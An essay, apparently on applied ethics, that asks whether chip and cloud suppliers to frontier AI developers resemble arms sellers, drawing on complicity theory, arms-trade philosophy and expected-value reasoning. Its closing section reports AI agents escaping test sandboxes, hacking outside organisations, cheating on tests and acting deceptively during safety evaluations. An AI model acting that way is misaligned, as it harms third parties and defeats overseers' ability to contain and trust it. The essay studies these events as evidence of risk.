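# Supplying frontier AI training: does the comparison with arms sellers hold when the customer's activity is mostly beneficial?

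## The sale to be judged and its two layers of dual use

A frontier model is an AI model about as capable as any that exists. Developers of these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, need very large amounts of computing. Most get it from suppliers, which are firms that sell AI chips, such as Nvidia, or rent out computing, such as Amazon and Microsoft. Google both develops models and supplies computing. Some critics compare these suppliers to arms sellers, because a model trained on their machines could contribute to a catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of very many deaths or even human extinction. Others dispute the comparison. One reason to doubt it is that AI chips have many uses besides frontier models, and frontier training is itself lawful and produces much that people want. Anyone judging a sale of chips to a frontier developer therefore has to weigh good and bad at two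 levels, across all the uses of AI chips and within frontier training, which is one of those uses.

### From the chip to the model

The product is the accelerator, a chip that performs many calculations at once. The best-known accelerators are graphics processing units, or GPUs, named for their original use, drawing images. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) traces the present era of AI to around 2010–2012, when researchers began training neural networks on GPUs.

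Suppose Nvidia sells a large batch of AI chips. The buyer is often not the AI developer that will use them. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud firms, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

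A chip supplier can be more closely tied to an AI developer than the word "sale" suggests. The Information's *Nvidia Moves to Backstop a Cloud Provider’s $45 Billion Anthropic Project* describes talks in which Nvidia would guarantee billions of dollars of debt for Nscale, a young cloud provider, to develop a 460-megawatt data centre that Anthropic plans to use. The parties had not signed when the story appeared. If they do, Nvidia will know who the end customer is and will have money at risk in the project. Amazon deals with Anthropic directly. It has filled a campus in Indiana with its own Trainium2 chips, which it rents to Anthropic.

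In the data centre, engineers link the accelerators so that thousands of them can work on one job, in this case a training run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages of such a run. In pre-training, the developer feeds a neural network billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound. When the network makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its connections, called "weights", to improve it slightly. This occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators for weeks or months. Post-training then refines the raw model, largely through reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards outputs it wants and penalises those it does not. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that this stage teaches models to solve science problems and write code, and also to be helpful, honest and harmless.

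Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* finds that final runs were a small share of research computing at OpenAI and the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax. Frontier developers also spend heavily on experiments to learn which ideas work at scale, and they use accelerators to run finished models for users. Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to research and development and about half to serving users. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, of which most went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers. A supplier that rents a cluster to a frontier developer is therefore providing for experiments, training and everyday service at once, in proportions that the developer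 sets. It seems fair to count the experiments as part of frontier training, since their purpose is a more capable model.

Once the model is ready, the developer adds an interface, filters and other software, and releases it to customers or keeps it for internal use. The batch of chips then affects the world through the model. A laboratory may find a drug candidate sooner, or a programmer may finish a week's work in an afternoon. The model could also contribute to catastrophe in two ways. One is misuse, in which someone uses it to do great harm, such as by building a biological weapon or attacking critical infrastructure. The other is loss of control, in which AI systems begin operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it.

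### Dual use and nested dual use

"Dual use" has at least two meanings, and *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Grinbaum and Adomaitis, 2023) discusses both. In the older meaning, which US export rules use, a dual-use item has civil applications as well as military, terrorist or weapons-of-mass-destruction ones. The other meaning developed in biology after the Fink report, a 2004 study by the US National Research Council. It covers research that could reasonably lead to knowledge or products that someone could divert to harmful ends, or that threaten public health or national security. The standard example is the work on H5N1 bird flu in which scientists altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between mammals. The scientists defended the work as essential to protecting the public, while critics replied that the experiments themselves had created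 a new pandemic risk.

A sale of accelerators raises both problems, so it is useful to define dual use broadly, as having both beneficial and harmful uses or effects. The definition includes effects to cover cases like the flu experiments, which can do harm even if nobody misuses them.

A broad definition of dual use also covers kitchen knives. Grinbaum and Adomaitis point out that these account for at least half of knife crimes, yet blaming the manufacturer would be very strange. They therefore propose counting a technology as dual use only if it has a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm through malevolent or negligent use. A single accelerator would not meet that test. Tens of thousands linked together for a frontier training run are much more likely to meet it, but only because of what the training may produce.

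"Nested dual use" describes that dependence. A dual-use input supports an activity that is itself dual use, and the harm is two steps from the sale. The first layer is the many uses of the chip or cloud service, including frontier training. The second layer is the mix of benefit and catastrophic risk from frontier training.

A rifle has a shorter chain. The factory delivers it to an army, which issues it to a soldier, who fires it or stands ready to. An army may use rifles to protect a population or to massacre one. But even when a rifle does good, by stopping or deterring an attacker, it does so through its power to wound and kill, and the soldier needs only the rifle and ammunition to inflict the injury. An accelerator, by contrast, does arithmetic that produces a model, and the harm critics fear can come only from the model, through what people do with it or through its own behaviour.

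The extra step does not by itself excuse a seller. Few would excuse a firm that knowingly sells barrel steel to a rifle factory just because it is also one step further back. It matters more how good and bad uses are mixed at each step, and whether a seller can do anything to separate them.

### Uses that a seller can separate, and effects that it cannot

At the first layer, a seller can often supply other uses of computing without supplying frontier developers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-equipped frontier developers together probably had less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI alone had some 10% to 15%. The rest went to uses such as the recommender systems that choose what people see on social media, smaller language models, image and audio generation, biology and robotics. These are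 separate activities, mostly by separate customers, so a supplier could turn away every frontier developer and still sell to drug companies, whose research would carry on.

The supplier would also have little trouble recognising these customers. Large-scale AI development takes thousands of specialised chips in one place and a great deal of electricity. A hospital, for example, would not need 460 megawatts. This is why Sastry and colleagues call computing detectable and quantifiable. They also call it excludable, because hardware is physical and its owner can keep people from using it.

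In practice, this sorting is rougher. A chip maker that sells to a cloud firm may not know which tenant will use the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists renting to outside customers and powering in-house AI laboratories among the main uses of the largest cloud firms' hardware, but describes the ranking of the categories as quite unclear. Tenants also change. xAI used the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis for its own models until it agreed in 2026 to rent all of it, equivalent to about 300,000 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators, to Anthropic. Screening buyers at the original sale would not have caught that change. A cloud provider is better placed to track who uses the chips, because it deals with the tenant for as long as the contract runs.

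The first layer may also be getting thinner. OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding computing faster than the world as a whole. In a deliberately naive illustration, Epoch AI assumes that the two hold 20% of the world's computing and quadruple theirs every year while the world's stock triples. Their share would then grow by a third each year, double in about two and a half years and pass 80% within five. Epoch AI does not expect growth at that pace to last without dramatic economic change. Still, a supplier cannot rely for long on most chips going elsewhere, as they did at the end of 2025.

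Picking customers does much less at the second layer, because the same model can be used for both harm and good. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced two products built on one model. The public got Fable, with safeguards that pass queries on some topics to a weaker model. A small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers got Mythos, with the safeguards lifted in some areas. The company wrote that, without safeguards, Fable's abilities in areas like cybersecurity could cause serious damage in the wrong hands. It also reported that these models had helped defenders secure critically important software and were speeding up the development of new therapies. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next versions, which kept this arrangement and again shared a single model.

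So the useful model and the dangerous one come out of the same training run, and the developer separates the two products afterwards with filters and a list of approved users. A supplier that wanted to support only the defenders would have no separate batch of chips to sell them. This is because the abilities are general. Finding a flaw in a program is the first step in both repairing and exploiting it, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that systems that write working code also help to create malware. With loss of control, the benefit and the danger are even harder to separate, because there need not be a malicious user whom anyone could exclude. An AI agent is useful partly because it can pursue a goal with little supervision, and that independence is also part of what makes losing control of it conceivable.

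Developers can partly separate the benefits from the risks. They can strip some dangerous knowledge from the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, test it, and hold it back if the tests go badly. Amodei (2026) argues on these grounds in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of disaster from AI depends heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it. He runs Anthropic, so he has an interest in the view that careful developers make a large difference, but the point seems right within limits. A supplier can therefore get a better mixture of benefit and risk at the second layer by preferring developers who take more care. But even the most careful developer's training run still produces both together, and users can sometimes get around the safeguards by rephrasing a harmful request or breaking it into smaller steps.

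As Sastry and colleagues stress, trained models are easy to copy and hard to keep from people, while chips are neither. If a model's weights leak, the developer's filters and approved lists no longer restrict its use. The supplier cannot separate the good from the bad in frontier training, but it controls one of the few inputs that anyone can physically withhold.

### Risk imposition and complicity

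Judging the sale requires two ideas from moral philosophy. The first is risk imposition, which means exposing other people to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. Someone who drives drunk through a village and hits nobody has still imposed a risk on the villagers. If frontier training carries catastrophic risk, the developer imposes that risk on almost everyone.

Complicity means responsibility for contributing to a wrong that another agent commits, as when somebody lends a ladder to a burglar. A supplier can therefore be complicit in the risk a developer imposes only if the developer is wrong to impose it. With the rifle, the wrong is usually clear, an unjustified killing, and the argument is about whether the seller shares in it, whereas people disagree about whether the accelerator's buyer is doing anything wrong.

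A supplier surely intends no harm, but Trusilo and Danks (2024) argue in *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility* that people are also responsible for uses they did not intend but could reasonably have foreseen. Their subject is developers of civilian AI whose systems end up in armed conflict. Someone who throws a rock at another person's head is still to blame if they refuse to think about where it will land. Trusilo and Danks answer the objection that nobody blames a hammer manufacturer for what people do with hammers by arguing that AI is useful in so many settings, and so widely known to be, that its use in conflict is plainly foreseeable. They allow that a developer who takes real steps to make such use less likely may be absolved. A separate argument is needed to extend this responsibility to a chip supplier, which is one step further from the harm.

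Somebody who has to judge such a sale would do well to take the questions in this order:

1. What does the comparison with arms sellers claim, and what do buyers of arms actually do with them?
2. Is frontier training mostly beneficial, once catastrophic risk enters the count?
3. May a developer impose that risk on people who never agreed to it?
4. If it may not, how much of the responsibility passes to the supplier?
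5. How does the expected harm from one more unit of computing compare with that from one more weapon?
6. Do suppliers to other beneficial activities that carry catastrophic risk make a closer comparison than arms sellers do?
7. Should the supplier sell, sell on conditions, or refuse?

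## What the arms comparison claims, and what arms buyers do

People who compare chip suppliers to arms sellers seldom spell out the argument. In steps, it would look something like this:

1. Someone who knowingly supplies an important means for a seriously harmful activity shares responsibility for the harm, even though somebody else does it.
2. Arms sellers do this, because their customers' core activity is seriously harmful.
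3. A frontier developer's core activity, training ever more capable models, is seriously harmful too.
4. Suppliers know that developers use their products for frontier training, and developers could not train on the same scale without them.
5. So suppliers bear responsibility like that of arms sellers.

Premise 1 is a principle about complicity, and it is stricter than anything US law applies to gun makers. Premise 4 is hard to deny when a supplier fills a whole campus with chips for one developer, as Amazon did for Anthropic. The second layer bears on premise 3, because if frontier training mostly leads to useful software and new medicines, it is not obviously "seriously harmful". A critic can fall back on a weaker premise, that training is wrong because of the risk it imposes, whatever good it also does. But the critic then has to argue for that premise. Much of the comparison's force comes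 from the fact that people already think they know what is wrong with arming a killer.

Premise 2 deserves more attention than it gets. If arms buyers also often do more good than harm, then the fact that AI developers do mostly good does not distinguish their suppliers from arms sellers.

### Arming an enemy and supplying a risky project

The best-known version of the comparison in 2026 was about a different case, selling chips to China. In January, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that selling US AI chips to China would be a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, as Harvey (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO*. Amodei explained his reasoning that month in *The Adolescence of Technology*, which describes a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning AI that amounts to a huge population of experts working together. He fears that a government in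 sole control of such AI could build unbeatable swarms of armed drones, read all the world's electronic communications and identify everyone who disagrees with it. He lists the Chinese Communist Party first among his worries, because China combines strong AI, an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. He calls chips and the tools for making them the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI, and would sell China neither. Some people defend the sales by arguing that they spread American technology around the world. Amodei compares this to arming North Korea and then boasting that Boeing made the missile casings.

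He objects to the buyer. In the same essay, he supports arming democracies with AI, within limits, so that they can defeat autocracies, which he says is why Anthropic provides AI to the defence and intelligence services of the United States and its allies. He also runs one of the largest customers for frontier computing, so he can hardly believe that supplying frontier training is like selling nuclear weapons regardless of who the customer is. He does list AI companies among the actors who might abuse AI to gain power, though he puts them last and admits that this is awkward for him to say.

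Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, replied in April on the podcast of Dwarkesh Patel, who said that he had not made up his mind and liked to argue against his guests. When Patel brought up the Boeing remark, Huang called the comparison "lunacy". Patel then suggested enriched uranium, which has both good and bad uses and which the United States would still not send to a rival. Huang called that a lousy analogy. Patel dropped the nuclear comparison but still argued that computing "enables a weapon of a kind". His example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had found thousands of serious flaws in the major operating systems and browsers. He said that more computing would let China train such a model sooner and run more copies of it, and that a million automated hackers are more dangerous than a thousand.

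Huang answered that the same could be said of microprocessors, memory chips or electricity. This is a better reply than the insults, because hardly anything in a modern army works without electricity, and if enabling a weapon were enough to make someone an arms dealer, power companies would be arms dealers. Patel pointed out that the United States does restrict exports of the technology for making the most advanced memory chips. It seems that the distinction has to be one of degree, depending on how much the product adds to the dangerous ability, how much else the buyer would do with it, and how easily the buyer could get it elsewhere. Accelerators in large numbers fall between electricity and enriched uranium on all these measures, which is probably why neither man could persuade the other.

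Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons* quotes Huang telling a Stanford class in May that a billion people have Nvidia GPUs, and that he recommends them to his own children but recommends atomic bombs to nobody. This is an argument from the first layer, the many uses of the chip. It works for the graphics card in a teenager's computer, but it does little for a cluster of a hundred thousand accelerators, which is not a consumer product. A reader who commented under the story suggested that one GPU is like a thousandth of a percent of a bomb factory. The comparison with a bomb factory is open to dispute, but it does account for scale.

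Congress has taken the arms comparison fairly literally. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in December 2025. w.media's *The House Foreign Affairs Committee advances the AI Overwatch Act* (2026) quotes him describing advanced AI chips as "the cutting edge of warfare". Khawam's *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (2026) presents the bill as a bipartisan bid for oversight after the Trump administration upended a long consensus on keeping the best chips from China. In June, a coalition letter publicised by the advocacy group FDD Action (2026) urged Congress to treat exports of chips that can train or run frontier models as foreign military sales, in which the government must notify Congress of a large arms deal in advance and Congress can try to stop it. Under the Senate version of the bill, as summarised in FDD Action's *S. 4456, AI OVERWATCH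 Act* (2026), the Commerce Department would have to make certain certifications and give Congress 30 days' notice before it licensed advanced chips for an adversary. The most capable chips could not go to adversaries at all, while trusted American firms would get faster approval for sales to allies.

The bill is close to becoming law. Its Senate sponsor, Jim Banks, got it into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill in July (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). On 3 December, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it to the final package. House and Senate leaders had already agreed, so his was the last approval needed, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. As Faisal describes it, the measure would bar sales of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell to China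 and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. Leaders had not yet released the text of the package when Faisal wrote on 4 December.

The Act copies the rules for arms sales, including their allowance for sales to friendly countries, and would speed up chip sales to those countries. It applies to exports, so Amazon could keep supplying Anthropic within the United States without asking Congress.

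People use the arms comparison to make two different claims. One is that selling chips to a hostile state arms that state. The other is that supplying a peaceful company is like selling arms, because the company's project might end in catastrophe.

The benefits of frontier training do little to weaken the claim about hostile states. Even if Chinese laboratories used nine tenths of their computing for medicine, shopping and homework, the Party could still deliberately take surveillance tools and cyberweapons from the same models. The good uses matter, because Chinese patients and programmers would lose something if the sales stopped, but those uses would not reassure anyone who fears what the state will do with the rest of the computing. Accordingly, Huang's stronger arguments had little to do with benefits to the Chinese. He said that China already has enough computing for what Patel feared,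 that rival researchers should talk to each other, and that Americans gain when the world builds on American chips.

Supplying OpenAI or Anthropic is different because hardly anybody believes that these companies want a catastrophe. A critic therefore cannot point to a hostile purpose and has to base premise 3 on risk alone. The second layer puts this risk-based claim in doubt, and the Davos version of the comparison gives it very little support.

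### What arms buyers do with their weapons

In *Weapons, Security, & Oppression*, James Christensen complains that political philosophers have virtually ignored the arms trade. He starts from the right to physical safety, which nobody denies. A state has a duty to protect its citizens, and it cannot do so without weapons, which deter some armed aggressors and repel others. No state can remove this need by abolishing weapons everywhere, and even after a general disarmament some states might hide their arsenals or build new ones. A country that cannot make good weapons therefore has to import them. A country that could make them, but less efficiently than others, may reasonably import them too and put its factories to better use. And if a state may buy weapons, somebody must be allowed to sell them.

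On this account, the core activity of many arms buyers is keeping people safe. Many of an army's weapons are never fired at anyone. A fighter aircraft can spend thirty years on patrol and do what its buyer hoped, if it deters a neighbour from attacking. It is hard to know how often this happens, because the neighbour may never have meant to attack, or may have responded to the purchase by arming as well. But the claim that arms have mostly beneficial effects is not absurd, and for a peaceful country with a dangerous neighbour it is probably right.

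Christensen limits the arms trade in two ways. First, he argues that some weapons pose an unacceptable threat to people who have done nothing to make themselves legitimate targets. Nerve gas drifts far from the battlefield, and land mines keep killing for years after a war. If nobody may use such a weapon, nobody may profit from enabling others to use it. The second limit concerns customers. A state that arms a regime which tortures dissidents or attacks its neighbours becomes complicit in that regime's crimes.

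The rule about customers may have exceptions. Christensen (2019) points out in *Arming the Outlaws* that an oppressive state can itself be the victim of an unjust attack. Its rulers may then protect their people even if they fight only to keep power. Arming a bad government may therefore sometimes protect the innocent, though Christensen keeps a general presumption against it.

Christensen holds governments to a stricter standard when they arm oppressive regimes in return for help against terrorists. They must show that the weapons will make their own citizens safer, when arming a hated regime can just as easily help the terrorists recruit. They must also show that they owe their citizens the extra safety, since extra protection is not always owed. For example, a wealthy mother with good locks and an alarm in a quiet neighbourhood does not wrong her child by declining to hire a security guard.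 Finally, they must explain why no acceptable alternative would work as well.

One could ask the same questions of a chip supplier that defends its sales by pointing to the cures a frontier model may bring. Are the cures likely? Do people have a strong enough claim to them to justify endangering everyone? Could a smaller, biology-only model deliver them with less danger? The comparison is imperfect because no frontier developer resembles a torturing regime. But if a defender of arms sales has to answer such questions, it is not clear why a defender of chip sales should not have to.

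Premise 2 is therefore weak. A firm that equips the army of a peaceful democracy and a smuggler who equips a militia on its way to a massacre are both arms sellers, but only the smuggler's customers fit the premise. Comparing Nvidia to an arms seller settles very little unless one specifies the kind of arms seller.

A critic who accepts Christensen's limits on arms sales could object that the customer is bad or that the weapon is bad. Frontier developers are hard to portray as outlaws, so the second objection looks more promising. An engineered disease that a model had helped to design would spread as nerve gas does, but further, and would kill people who had threatened nobody. An AI system that had escaped human control might do the same. The obvious weakness in this comparison is that Christensen's argument against selling nerve gas shells depends on their one use being unacceptable, while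 a frontier model has a great many acceptable uses.

### When someone else would sell it

Sellers under criticism often say that the customer could get the same thing elsewhere. Christensen, in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* (2020), calls this the inconsequence argument. On this argument, a sale that changes nothing for the victims does them no harm, and so may be permissible. People used it to defend arms transfers to South Africa under apartheid. Philip Hammond used it as British foreign secretary, after the Hong Kong police had fired British-made tear gas at peaceful protesters in 2014. He said the police could have bought the gas from the United States, so its origin was "a rather immaterial point". Huang made a similar argument when he told Patel that an Nvidia product is "a chip that they can make themselves".

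The argument appeals most to consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes, but it also appeals to other people. In a case by the philosopher Bernard Williams, a soldier is about to shoot twenty villagers and offers to spare nineteen if a traveller called Jim will kill one. Many people who would normally forbid killing the innocent think Jim is allowed to do this. But they would not let him save the villagers by killing someone from the next village, whom the soldier had not threatened. So it seems to matter to them that the villager Jim kills would have died anyway.

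Victor Tadros, another philosopher, altered the case. In his version, the soldier means to kill only one villager, and if Jim does it for him, Jim gets some jelly beans that would otherwise go to waste. The villager is no worse off, yet Tadros thinks this is surely wrong. An arms firm that profits from a sale somebody else would have made seems uncomfortably similar to Jim. Christensen notes, however, that Jim has to kill the villager to get his reward, whereas an exporter only has to deliver the goods. If rebels blew up the weapons the next day, the exporter's plan would still have succeeded.

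The easiest way to answer the inconsequence argument is to dispute its claim that the sale makes no difference. A new seller may push prices down, letting an oppressive regime buy more weapons. Customers also usually choose a supplier for some advantage, such as quality or price. Christensen concludes that anyone deciding on a sale to such a regime should presume it will make a difference until the evidence shows otherwise. An official who approves a sale without looking at the evidence seems to act wrongly, even if the sale turns out to change nothing.

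This presumption fits Huang's case well, because he supplied the evidence for it himself. Asked why the Chinese buy from Nvidia if they can make their own chips, he said that Nvidia's are better. Patel asked how Nvidia could expect to beat Huawei, China's leading chip firm, on quality if China would do the same things without Nvidia. Huang answered that people without a better choice take the only one they have. That is true, but a customer who has to use a worse chip has less computing in the meantime, and Patel and Amodei are worried about the next few years. Patel put the performance of Huawei's 910C chip at a third to a half of that of Nvidia's H200. Huang replied that the Chinese would use twice as many, since they have plenty of energy.

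In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, Zvi Mowshowitz accuses Huang of inconsistency. As he summarizes it, Huang claims that Nvidia's sales have no effect on China's access to computing, yet decide whether Chinese programmers stay on Nvidia's software. These claims could both be true only if Huawei could supply as much useful computing as Nvidia would have, which is hard to believe given Huang's own praise of Nvidia's chips. Mowshowitz discloses that he owns Nvidia shares, which would give him a financial reason to side with Huang.

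A supplier to a peaceful American developer is in a different position. Anthropic, for example, runs its models on Nvidia's GPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPUs. If one of these suppliers refused to sell to it, the others would want the business, though they might not have enough chips because accelerators are scarce. A developer that was turned away would therefore have to wait or pay more. But the supplier would sell the chips to its next customer, and if that were another frontier developer, the total amount of frontier training would be about the same. Refusing one customer in such a market may mostly change who runs the risk. To reduce frontier training itself, a supplier would have to turn away all frontier developers and sell to other users of AI chips.

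Some replies to the inconsequence argument work even if the sale makes no material difference. Christensen sketches one about exploitation. The victims of an oppressive regime are badly off partly because so many firms are willing to arm it. A seller who says "they would only have bought it elsewhere" is using that misfortune as an opportunity. A funeral director also makes money from misfortune, but does so by easing grief. Christensen thinks the objection has potential but does not develop it.

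A chip supplier resembles both of these people. Insofar as its chips help find new drugs, it is in the funeral director's position, since it earns money from disease by relieving it. But when it says that the developer would have imposed the catastrophic risk anyway, it takes the public's exposure as a given and profits from it. The exploitation charge is therefore weaker against a chip supplier than against a seller of tear gas, but it still has some merit.

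Christensen's preferred reply concerns what he calls expressed harms, the harms done by what a sale expresses. If Britain sells the tear gas in place of the United States, the gas does no more damage than American gas would have done, but what the sale expresses does additional harm, which leaves the protesters worse off. This reply seems to apply poorly to chips, because it is hard to see how renting computing to a company that makes coding tools insults anyone. At most, the supplier shows indifference to the danger, and it would not show even that if it asked its customer serious questions about safety.

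Christensen also assumes, to keep the argument simple, that the sale brings no benefits of its own. He says politicians who can point to benefits usually do so instead of arguing that someone else would make the sale. A chip supplier can point to benefits, but it cannot consistently use both defences. If another firm would have supplied the same training, the supplier caused neither the risk nor any cures that result.

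### Harm as a means and harm as a side effect

Arms sellers and chip suppliers may both have customers who do mostly good, and both may want only to be paid, foreseeing the harm but not intending it. They differ in how their customers bring about the good.

A weapon does good through its power to hurt, which, as Christensen observes, is what people buy it for. Frontier training can succeed without anyone being hurt or afraid. A rifle that could not wound would be useless to a soldier, and would not deter anyone who knew about the defect. A model that could not help anyone make a biological weapon could still write software and explain tax forms, and would lose very few customers. Developers even pay to get closer to such a model, whereas no arms maker would pay to make its rifles harmless to their targets. Anthropic runs a classifier, a separate program that detects and blocks outputs related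 to biological weapons, and Amodei writes that for some models it makes up close to 5% of the total cost of serving users.

Many philosophers think that this kind of difference matters morally. Suppose a pilot bombs an arms factory, knowing that the explosion will kill some people who live nearby. Another pilot bombs the same houses in order to kill the residents and frighten the enemy into surrender. Under the traditional doctrine of double effect, the second bombing is much harder to justify because the deaths are the means to the pilot's goal. The doctrine permits the first bombing if the good it achieves outweighs the deaths and there is no less deadly way to achieve it.

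In the comparison between chips and arms, the distinction applies to the customers. Christensen's exploding shipment shows that an arms exporter's plan need not include anyone being hurt, and Nvidia's plan doesn't either. But a supplier's responsibility depends partly on what its customer is doing, and a soldier aiming at a person is doing something different from an engineer training a model.

There is a good case that this difference is large. Because harm is not part of the developer's purpose, the developer can reduce it and still get what it wants. A supplier can therefore ask for more testing or better security without asking the developer to give up its business, whereas an arms seller cannot ask an army to buy harmless rifles. The benefits also differ, since a rifle that makes one country safer may make its neighbor feel less safe, while a new antibiotic threatens no one. Christensen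 presumes that arming a bad regime will hurt somebody because people buy weapons to affect others, whereas they buy pizzas and novels mainly for the effect on themselves. Much of what people do with AI models is closer to buying a novel. A programmer who asks for a working program wants the program itself, so this presumption does not apply to the developer's ordinary business.

One argument that arms buyers differ little from frontier AI developers is that some weapons are never fired. A deterrent that works hurts no one, and its owner would prefer never to use it. Such a weapon must still be able to hurt people, whereas a model need not be, but that contrast is smaller than the one between shooting people and curing them. Some of the benefit of frontier models also comes through force. Amodei wants democracies to use AI to match and outclass autocracies militarily, and his company serves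 defence agencies for that reason. To that extent, the developer is making weapons, and its suppliers are literally supplying a weapons maker. Military use is only part of what the models are for, although its share could grow.

The hardest point for the suppliers is who would be harmed. A soldier who repels an invasion harms people as a means, but they are attackers, who have given up their claim not to be shot at. A catastrophe from frontier AI would kill people who had attacked no one, most of whom had no say in the matter. On this count, a careful defender's rifle is easier to justify than a frontier model. The deaths from AI would be a side effect, but the doctrine of double effect excuses side effects only if the good outweighs them.

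Unlike a murderous regime buying arms, an ordinary developer does not need to harm anyone to achieve its aims. This difference seems enough to show that the developer's supplier is not an accomplice to violence, as the regime's arms seller is, but not enough to make the training permissible. A drunk driver passing through a village does not need to hit anybody to get home, but he acts wrongly because the danger to the villagers is too great for anything he gains. Ambulance drivers also endanger people when they speed through villages, and hardly anyone objects, because somebody's life may depend on the trip. Whether frontier training is more like the drunk man's drive or the ambulance's depends on how much good it does and how dangerous it is.

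## Whether frontier training is mostly beneficial

People who call frontier training mostly beneficial may mean that most uses of the models are good, that the training will probably leave the world better off, or that it has positive expected value (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability).

Suppose a training run has a 99% chance of leading to cures that save 10 million lives, and a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people alive. The expected gain is 9.9 million lives (99% of 10 million) and the expected loss is 80 million (1% of 8 billion). On average, that is a net loss of about 70 million lives, even though the outcome would very probably be good and nearly every use of the model might be good too. If the cures would save 100 million people instead, the expected gain would be 99 million lives, which is more than the expected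 loss.

The drunk driver's trip through the village is similar, since he will most likely get home without hitting anyone. Pointing to the good uses of AI therefore doesn't answer a critic of chip sales who is worried about the 1%.

### What people get from the models

Only benefits that depend on frontier models count here. A system built just to find tumours in scans may save lives, but a hospital could have one even if nobody trained a frontier model.

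The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al.) estimates that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. They use chatbots to write, learn, solve problems and look things up. Such heavy use is only weak evidence of benefit. Regular users presumably get something out of these systems, but people also return regularly to slot machines, which can harm them.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) gives better evidence. It describes a tool that OpenAI and Penda Health built on GPT-4o for Penda's clinics in Nairobi. The tool reads a patient's record at moments such as diagnosis and the choice of treatment, and warns the clinician of possible mistakes. The researchers gave it to some clinicians and not to others, and compared 39,849 visits. Independent doctors who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment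 errors among the clinicians who had the tool. But when staff phoned patients afterwards, the patients' accounts of how they were doing did not differ significantly between the two groups.

The tool may still have helped patients, despite that last result. Many primary care patients get better whatever the clinician does, so only a very large study could detect a benefit to the few who would not have. But the researchers established only that clinicians made fewer mistakes, which is not quite the same as patients being healthier. OpenAI also had an interest in a good result.

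The evidence for the larger hoped-for benefits is weaker. Anthropic says that its Mythos models helped defenders secure critical software and sped up work on new therapies, but this is a company's account of its own products, without a comparison group. The claims may well be true. When a defender finds and repairs a serious flaw, that is a real gain, even without a randomised trial to show it. But it is hard to say how many attacks the repairs prevented, or how many patients will get a drug sooner.

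Everyday use also does harm. Bengio and colleagues describe scams, fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images, which are well documented, though nobody has good data on how common they are. They also cite OpenAI's finding that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 490,000 people, show signs of an acute crisis such as psychosis or mania. Many of them would have been ill anyway, and there is no clear evidence that chatbots cause such illness, though they may worsen it in people who are already vulnerable.

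Most uses of frontier models are probably good or at least harmless, though nobody has counted them all. But a count of uses can't show whether the benefits outweigh the harms, because it gives a soup recipe the same weight as instructions for making a pathogen. If a billion people used a model well and one person used it to start a pandemic, almost every use would be good, yet the pandemic could do more harm than all the other uses did good.

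### The evidence of catastrophic risk

Until 2026, concerns about loss of control rested mostly on theory and laboratory experiments. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a "warning shot" and concedes that capable agents can now take dangerous actions that no human directed. The model mainly responsible was for internal research only. A developer can therefore endanger outsiders with a model it hasn't released, and the approved-user lists and filters on its products don't prevent this.

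Other developers had similar problems. Chan's (2026) *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reported that Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found that its models had hacked into three organisations. Anthropic said the models had gone through their usual safety training but ran without the filters and monitoring that accompany a public release. In August, Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* described a British safety evaluation in which agents built on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models took unauthorised actions online.

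Nobody died in these incidents, and the companies regained control. The OpenAI agents were largely trying to cheat on a test, not to escape human control. But an agent that breaks into another company to get a test answer does serious harm for a trivial goal, and a more capable agent with the same habit would be much more dangerous. The incidents are also evidence against the assumption that developers can contain a dangerous model while they study it.

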